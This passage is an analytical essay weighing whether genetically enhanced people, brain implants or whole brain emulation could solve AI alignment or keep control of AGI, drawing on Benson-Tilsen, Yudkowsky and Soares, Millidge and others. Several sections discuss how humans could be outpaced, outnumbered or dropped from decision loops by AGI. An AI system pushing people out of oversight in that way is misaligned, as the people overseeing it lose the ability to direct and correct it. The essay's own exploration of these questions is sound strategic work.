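Enhancing adults would avoid the twenty-year wait, because they could start work immediately. One proposal is to send gene editors into the brain. The editors would have to cross the blood-brain barrier and reach a very large number of cells without damaging them. They would also arrive late, since many genes that shape the brain act mainly in childhood and an adult brain has already lost many of its original connections. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

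Denecke and Korpan are more hopeful, arguing in a 2023 analysis that adults might be able to raise their intelligence significantly by editing their brains. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's website, links to their analysis. Benson-Tilsen considers transplanting neurons, and using signalling molecules to return parts of the brain to a more childlike state, but he isn't confident in either, and both could harm a healthy person.

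Adult methods might not even be quicker. In a *FAQ* (2026), Benson-Tilsen points out that billions of people already provide data on which genes go with intelligence, while nobody has comparable data on treatments for adult brains. Researchers would have to try a treatment on volunteers and wait months or years to see whether their thinking improved before trying another. He thinks this would take decades without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That seems plausible if early attempts fail, but a single lucky treatment would shorten that time considerably.

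### Seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen wants many people whose ability is seven standard deviations above average. This would be an IQ of 205, but the number means very little because IQ scores are based on comparisons between people. By his figures, about one person in a trillion would be this able by chance. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been such a person. He sets the target this high because he thinks people need to solve philosophical problems beyond anyone alive, and he stops there because going further adds risk.

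Iterated selection wouldn't easily raise ability by seven standard deviations. Starting from average parents, it would have to raise the polygenic score by about 21 standard deviations if the score's correlation with ability is one third, or by about 16 if the correlation is 0.45. Starting with unusually able donors would help, as would scores that predict ability more accurately.

The best-known objection is Algernon's law, named after a mouse in a Daniel Keyes story that becomes a genius after an operation, then declines and dies. As Benson-Tilsen states the law, if evolution could have made a change to human brains but didn't, the change probably has no effect on reproduction or reduces it. So if intelligence helped our ancestors have children, any easy way to increase it should have a hidden drawback.

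Benson-Tilsen lists several ways around this. A bigger brain might have starved someone 50,000 years ago, but people today can easily get the extra food it needs. Parents may also care more about a child's intelligence than about how many grandchildren they get. Finally, natural selection is too weak to fully clear out slightly harmful mutations, which keep appearing, so a laboratory could remove many of those that remain.

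These replies seem fairly good for methods that only recombine variants people already carry, since many people have unusually many of the helpful variants and live normal lives. The objection is stronger against a drug that pushes the whole brain in one direction. But even ordinary variants could have side effects. Carmi Lab warns that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with higher risks of anorexia and autism. The developers of the commercial score, who have an interest in the result, found instead that among more than 5,000 American children, those with higher scores had no more autistic traits and fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder.

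That evidence covers only people within the normal range. Using a polygenic score means assuming that effects keep adding up, so that a hundredth helpful variant does as much as the first. Nobody can check this at levels of ability that no one has reached. Chicken breeders have pushed growth far beyond anything in the original flocks, which suggests that effects can keep adding up far beyond the normal range. But many of those birds have bad legs and weak hearts, because the rest of the body didn't keep up with the growth.

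Branwen estimates that a clone of the most gifted possible donor would be three or four standard deviations (45 to 60 points) above average, less than the donor because part of the donor's ability was luck. Cloning wouldn't require knowing which genes matter, and it would copy a genome that has already produced a healthy adult. Human cloning isn't a serious plan, because it is illegal in many places and has its own dangers. Still, the estimate makes gains of up to about 60 points much easier to believe in than gains of 105.

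### A childhood and a doubling time

A child conceived today would turn twenty in 2047, and most researchers need several more years of training after that. METR's November 2026 update estimates that AI's time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double 66 times before the child turned twenty.

This is not a forecast. If AI started with tasks that take a person one day, 66 doublings would lead to tasks that take a person more than ten million times the age of the universe. No such tasks exist, and METR couldn't time people doing them. The trend also depends on money, chips and electricity, which can't keep growing at the same pace for twenty years. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so even a very long time horizon wouldn't prove that an AI could run a country.

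But AI can reach career-length tasks by the time the child grows up even if its progress is much slower than that. A forty-year career is about 10,000 working days. Going from one-day tasks to 10,000-day tasks takes just over 13 doublings, which is four years at the current rate. If each doubling took 18 months, it would take twenty years, so AI progress could become five times slower and still reach career-length tasks just as the child turned twenty. The stronger enhancement methods also have yet to be invented. If the missing biology takes another ten years, the first strongly enhanced adults would arrive around 2057.

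### If AGI is late

Benson-Tilsen accepts that enhancing children is almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will. He thinks AI has become skilled mostly by copying what humans wrote, so its skills make it look more generally intelligent than it is. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because that research was never limited by how fast people could write code. The second claim looks weaker now that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The first is harder to test, but it is weak evidence about how far AI can get once it learns from its own experiments.

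Benson-Tilsen's main reply works even for someone who expects AGI fairly soon. Suppose AGI, if it hasn't yet arrived, has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is then 36% after 20 years and 21% after 30. With a 10% chance each year, these fall to 12% and 4%. He imagines a project that gets the world to safety in 40 years instead of 50. The project makes a difference if AGI would have arrived between years 40 and 50, which has a probability of about 5% with the lower annual chance and 1% with the higher one. He thinks reducing the risk of extinction by even one percentage point is worth a great deal.

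The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that enhancement is sure to work and that AGI without it is sure to be a disaster. If enhanced people had a one in five chance of finding a solution, 5% would become 1%, and 1% would become 0.2%. Those numbers could still justify some spending on enhancement, since very few people work on it, but they are too low for anyone to rely on it.

Governments could also delay AGI. Benson-Tilsen thinks a pause needs something to wait for, and that getting enhancement a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. This is probably the best argument for starting enhancement research now, because a thirty-year pause without it would end with people about as capable as today's in charge. But rival governments would have to keep to the pause for longer than most politicians' careers. He also suggests that people would have less reason to build AGI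 if they expected smarter humans to make many of the same discoveries, though he doubts the effect would be large.

Most of this case assumes that alignment is still unsolved. The page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website expresses the hope that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" could solve it. If ordinary researchers solve it first, enhancement no longer has to arrive before AGI, only before people lose the ability to take back control. An aligned AGI could help find the missing steps in stem cell biology, and parents could decide about enhancement with much better evidence. Unless the AGI also found a way to enhance adults, though, enhanced children would still need to grow up. By then, people might have spent twenty years handing decisions over to AGI, and some of that could be very hard to reverse.

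### Money, law and public opinion

Venture capitalists are funding embryo screening, according to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026). Far less money goes to strong enhancement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, planned to give about $2–4 million in 2026 to projects on human enhancement and empowerment. In his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen asks readers whether they would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up enhancement. However, fertility and disease researchers need most of the same technology, so people with no interest in raising intelligence may fund some of the missing steps.

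Screening embryos for intelligence is legal in the United States. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of intelligence, height and eye colour along with screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. But in 2015, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it renewed the ban in later years. While the ban stands, an American company can test edited cells in a laboratory but cannot legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

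Professional organisations have called the promise of smarter children premature and reckless, and Porneso notes that scientists are divided. An opinion article in Live Science (2026) argues that embryo scoring badly needs regulation. Regulators could start with companies' claims, since *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out that the scores are more useful for populations than for individuals. Many people also associate any attempt to breed for intelligence with eugenics, which led to forced sterilisation and mass murder in the twentieth century. A voluntary choice by parents is very different, but a government that wanted enhanced officials to keep up with its AGIs might not leave the choice to parents.

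The public seems more open to screening than the professions are. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. Asked in general terms, people preferred screening for disease. But when 1,467 Americans chose between pairs of embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. They were only answering a questionnaire, though, and actual screening requires IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant. The study also didn't ask whether people would want a child unlike anyone who has ever lived, which is quite different from wanting to spare a child a disadvantage.

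## Whether enhanced descendants could control AGI

Suppose the biology works and strongly enhanced adults start their careers in the 2050s. If nobody has built AGI yet, they could try to solve alignment first. If AGI already exists and does what its principals want, they could try to govern it. People often conflate these two hopes, but enhanced people who could solve alignment might still be unable to govern AGI.

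### Solving alignment and governing AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want enhanced people to solve alignment. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists who felt they knew how to make gold but didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that much cleverer people would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't. These people would need years or decades, so the AI companies would have to shut down first. They would have to be clever enough to build a superintelligence that stays aligned, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask them to keep up with it.

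Benson-Tilsen likewise wants people who can "navigate the creation of AGI". His *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification) adds that smarter AI researchers would recognise the danger sooner, much as someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. Those who continued their work anyway would find it harder to dismiss critics who were obviously cleverer and better informed. He also thinks that if enhancement were available to everyone, it would help the majority restrain a reckless minority. This comes closest to the second job, but his argument only requires people to restrain AI developers, not to supervise a finished AGI.

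In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), he sets out the case against his own view. AI research attracts clever people and pays well, so enhancement could bring AGI sooner. Many people can work at once on making AI more capable, because each can try a different experiment. Alignment researchers all have to understand the same hard constraints before they can contribute, so adding people helps less. He still expects enhancement to reduce the risk overall.

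If ordinary researchers solve alignment, enhanced humans won't be needed for that task, and far fewer people argue that they could control AGI. The forum post *Biological superintelligence* claims that emulated, implanted or engineered brains would avoid the alignment and control problems entirely, provided they arrive before AGI. But it proposes enhanced minds as an alternative to AGI and doesn't explain how they would control one.

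### Which gaps biology could narrow

Enhancement looks most promising for improving understanding. A much more able person could follow longer arguments, keep more of a plan in mind, and notice sooner that two parts of a report are inconsistent. Memory might improve too, but a person would still have to read something to remember it. A new copy of an AI starts with everything the original has learned.

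Matching an AGI's speed would be much harder. If an AGI thinks 100 times as fast as an ordinary person, it has the equivalent of about four days to think during its board's one-hour meeting. If enhanced directors finish the same meeting in half an hour, it still has about two days. Embryo selection is unlikely to close this gap, because it only recombines existing genetic variants and nobody alive thinks 100 times faster than everyone else.

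Enhanced people couldn't be copied the way AGIs can. Even a clone starts as a baby, takes twenty years to grow up, and remembers nothing the donor knew. So enhanced people would also be badly outnumbered. If a country raised 100,000 of them a year for twenty years, it would have two million. If it also ran a billion AGIs, each enhanced person would have to supervise 500, which leaves just under a minute per AGI in an eight-hour day. Doubling the number of supervisors would take decades, while the country could double the number of AGIs by buying more computers.

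### How much a ruler has to understand

To control an aligned AGI, its principals need to understand enough to choose its goals, notice when they aren't getting what they wanted, and correct it. They don't need to outthink it, because it isn't their opponent. If they did, the gaps above would more or less rule out control.

In the factory example, each of the manager's ten instructions left the AI about 100 of its 1,000 options. If an enhanced manager could tell 100 instructions apart, each instruction would leave the AI about ten options. That manager would have more control, despite still being far less capable than the AI. But if the AI has 10,000 options by the time the manager grows up, each instruction would again leave it about 100.

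Enhanced people could also follow more of an AGI's explanations. More able grandmasters could presumably have learned some of the AlphaZero concepts that looked too hard to teach. Similarly, each gain in human ability would let people check some decisions they would otherwise have to take on trust. This is probably the best argument for giving enhanced people the second job. Its strength depends on how many of an AGI's important decisions lie just beyond what people can understand today, because another 50 IQ points would make little difference to decisions that lie far beyond it.

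More ability doesn't guarantee better judgment. Benson-Tilsen compares enhancement that raises only IQ to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. One commenter estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 but that almost none of them were trying to reduce the danger from AI, and concluded that intelligence might have surprisingly little to do with strategic competence. Another commenter thought 11 million was far too high. Some of those people may also have considered the danger and disagreed about it. Still, a ruler's most important decisions are about what to want and whom to believe, and nobody knows how much a higher IQ would help with those.

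### Brain implants

Perhaps electronics could help where genes can't. In November 2026, Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced that American regulators had approved its pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has already worked with more than 30 participants. The implant picks up brain activity that goes with an intended movement, and software turns it into commands for a computer. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and can now move a cursor by thinking. This is a huge gain for him, but the implant does what a hand would do and doesn't improve anybody's thinking.

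According to Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Even with enough connections, nobody knows how to write software that would send useful signals back to the brain. Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, because neurons can already adapt to signals from other neurons. But two people who share their thoughts would still think at roughly human speed.

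### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would run a detailed model of a brain on a computer. Because an emulated person would be software, emulation is the only kind of enhancement that could let people match AGI's speed and ability to be copied.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces what causes a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to reproduce the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. The difference matters for control of AGI because a convincing simulation of a trusted leader would just be another AI.

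At the current rate of progress, emulating a human brain is a very long way off. Nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at single-neuron resolution. The largest piece of human brain that scientists have mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In recent work on zebrafish larvae, mapping cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The images would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

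Research on flies is much further along. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a map of a complete male fruit fly brain. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fly's 139,255 neurons controlling a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly can't form memories, because the model has no rules for how its connections change. A human emulation with the same defect couldn't remember what it had told the AGI to do. Benson-Tilsen also points out that scientists know little about processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and he thinks these are essential to the kind of thinking that matters. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to model the human brain using five years of new data,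 and notes doubts about whether the model would be feasible or useful.

Aligned AGI might solve these problems much faster than people could. However, Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation is more likely than the other methods to distort a person's values. The brain structures beneath the cortex are especially important for values, and they are more varied than the cortex, so modeling them accurately would take more work. An emulated ruler would also escape the limits that make an ordinary one fairly safe, because someone who could run a million copies of themselves wouldn't need other people to staff a civil service and could outvote a city.

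### The slow half of a hybrid

Yampolskiy expects any combination of human and machine to end with the machine operating without the human, either openly or in effect. The machine would keep improving while the brain would not, so the person would become "nothing but a bottleneck" with nothing of value to offer.

Enhancement weakens the pressure to remove people from decisions but doesn't end it. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to approve a plan that a machine takes 990 minutes to carry out. Leaving the person out would save only 1% of the time. If the machine becomes 1,000 times faster, it needs about one minute, and leaving the person out makes the whole process 11 times as fast. If enhancement lets the person decide in five minutes, leaving them out still makes the process six times as fast.

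The best reply is that the person is there to choose the goal, not to make things faster. A taxi would lose less time if it didn't wait for the passenger to name a destination, but then there would be no reason for the trip. An intent-aligned machine has no motive of its own to get rid of the person it works for. *Cognitive Architecture for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Intelligence* (2022) proposes a similar arrangement, in which people keep control of strategic goals and certain "taboos", though it too warns that the machine could become dominant. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a forum post about people with advanced implants, suggests passing the machine's intermediate results back through the brain every few steps so that the person could notice where their thinking was going.

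This reply is fairly convincing against the claim that the human part must disappear, though people could still remove themselves to keep up with faster rivals. A person could cause much less delay by setting goals only once a year, but they would then be much like the directors of the AI-run company.

### Would the enhanced need aligning too?

Beren Millidge thinks enhanced people would themselves have to be trustworthy, and that making them so is "a deeper and more intractable alignment problem than AI alignment".

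Developers can pause an AI, test copies of it under different conditions, read much of its reasoning, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong, none of which is possible with a person. Testing whether a change in genes or upbringing makes people kinder takes about twenty years, and each child turns out differently. People also want power and status, and some lie very well. If society came to depend on enhanced people for its ideas and wealth, everyone else could lose influence to them, much as they might to AI.

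The forum writer kh disagrees in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. kh argues that similar minds tend to have similar values. People base their idea of good values largely on the values humans already have, so making more humans is a decent way to get those values again. Enhancement would also be slow enough for parents, voters and legislators to think about each step, and they know much more about raising children than about training AIs. At first, brain size and the supply of helpful genetic variants would limit how much anyone could be enhanced. Enhanced children would grow up in many families and countries, so no single laboratory would control them. One commenter wouldn't mind if 1% of them were psychopaths, because the others could deal with that 1%.

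Millidge and kh could both be right, because enhanced people might be much harder to correct than AIs but need much less correction. If alignment is solved, though, Millidge's position becomes stronger relative to kh's, because the main remaining danger is what the AI's principal wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, are enhanced slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They accept that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. Their conditions are for a small group building superintelligence, but these conditions seem at least as important for people who would govern it.

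The first condition is hard to combine with the strongest methods, which work on embryos, because an embryo can't show altruism. Adults can, but treatments for adults would probably add much less ability. The post on implants suggests choosing people with long records of helping others and interviewing their friends and relatives. A commenter would look for people who had kept promises to their own disadvantage without expecting a reward. Benson-Tilsen thinks limiting enhancement to good people is mostly infeasible and morally fraught, so he assumes anyone can have it. Parents could try to select embryos for kindness, but a commenter on kh's note warns that personality is harder to measure than IQ, and that a parent or a government might prefer very obedient children.

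### Values over many generations

Altruistic rulers may have descendants with different values. If each generation kept 95% of its parents' values, about 60% would remain after ten generations and about 8% after fifty. Values can't really be measured in percentages, but small changes can add up in a similar way.

Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that human values came from harsh competition for survival. Slack, the freedom to do something other than what survival requires, tends to make values drift. If he is right, the values of people with aligned AGI might drift unusually fast, because they would have far more slack than anyone before them. But competition also produced plenty of cruelty, so losing some of what it selected for might be an improvement.

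Values can drift without a loss of control. Chin and colleagues count the ability to revise goals as part of control, and most people are glad that they no longer share their ancestors' views on slavery. kh distinguishes development that careful reflection would support from development that is merely likely. People have difficulty telling which kind they have undergone, because those whose values have drifted usually approve of the values they ended up with.

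Aligned AGI would let people choose whether to preserve their values or let them drift. If it obeys whoever is in charge at the time, it will help values drift wherever those people take them. If it holds everyone to its founders' wishes, the founders' values could last for thousands of years, but their descendants would not control the AGI. A compromise might let each generation change the AGI's goals only slowly and with broad agreement. This would protect people from passing enthusiasms but also delay the correction of serious mistakes.

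### Enhanced and unenhanced people

Conflict between enhanced and unenhanced people could begin within a single generation. One commenter on kh's note doubts that society would split into two castes. Parents would want different amounts of enhancement, the technology would improve gradually, and genes only partly determine ability, so people would form a continuum. The commenter admits the argument may need numbers. If enhancement adds 7 IQ points and both groups vary as much as people do today, a random unenhanced person will outscore a random enhanced one about 37% of the time. If it adds 50 points, this falls to about 1%. The argument is convincing for today's embryo selection, but much less so for the larger enhancements that might help anyone govern AGI.

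The same commenter guesses that strong enhancement could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000 per embryo, and suggests vouchers that parents could spend as they chose, so that no official decides which traits are best. But price may not be the main barrier, because even free embryo enhancement would come too late for everyone already born, and some parents would refuse it.

Benson-Tilsen worries that a large early group of enhanced people might form a close community, share blind spots, and persuade everyone else to trust them too much. Ordinary people would find it harder to tell when enhanced people were lying or mistaken, and might lose hope of having any say in the future. This is much like Rost's problem with a superintelligent authority, except that the rulers are human.

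kh is more hopeful. Enhanced people would still be expensive to raise and feed, so people of average ability could probably keep finding work for a long time. All humans also need roughly the same environment, and a law that stops someone from cheating the parents of an enhanced child out of their property would naturally protect the Amish as well. The argument about work fails once AGI can do the work cheaply, but the other two still hold. Ordinary people could also have AI advisers of their own, but they couldn't check the advice, which is the problem that enhancement was supposed to solve.

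### Whether this would be human control

Yampolskiy allows that genetic enhancement or uploading might keep people from becoming a bottleneck, but he thinks either would replace humanity with "essentially a different species of Homo". By contrast, kh thinks that even if enhanced people killed everyone else, which would be a very bad thing to do, the result would "still be a human future".

Neither species nor ancestry seems to settle whether humans would be in control. The people of 1800 control nothing today, yet hardly anyone thinks humanity has lost control as a result. Each generation raised the next, argued with it, and shared institutions with it for decades while handing over power. Enhanced descendants could inherit power in the same way if the change were slow and unenhanced people could still vote them out. Emulated people who surpassed everyone else within a few years probably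 couldn't, even if they all remembered a human childhood.

For an unenhanced person alive at the time, what she can still decide for herself may matter more than her rulers' ancestry. If enhanced officials direct the AGI and she can't understand, contest or change what they do, humans are in control only in the weak sense that the officials are human.
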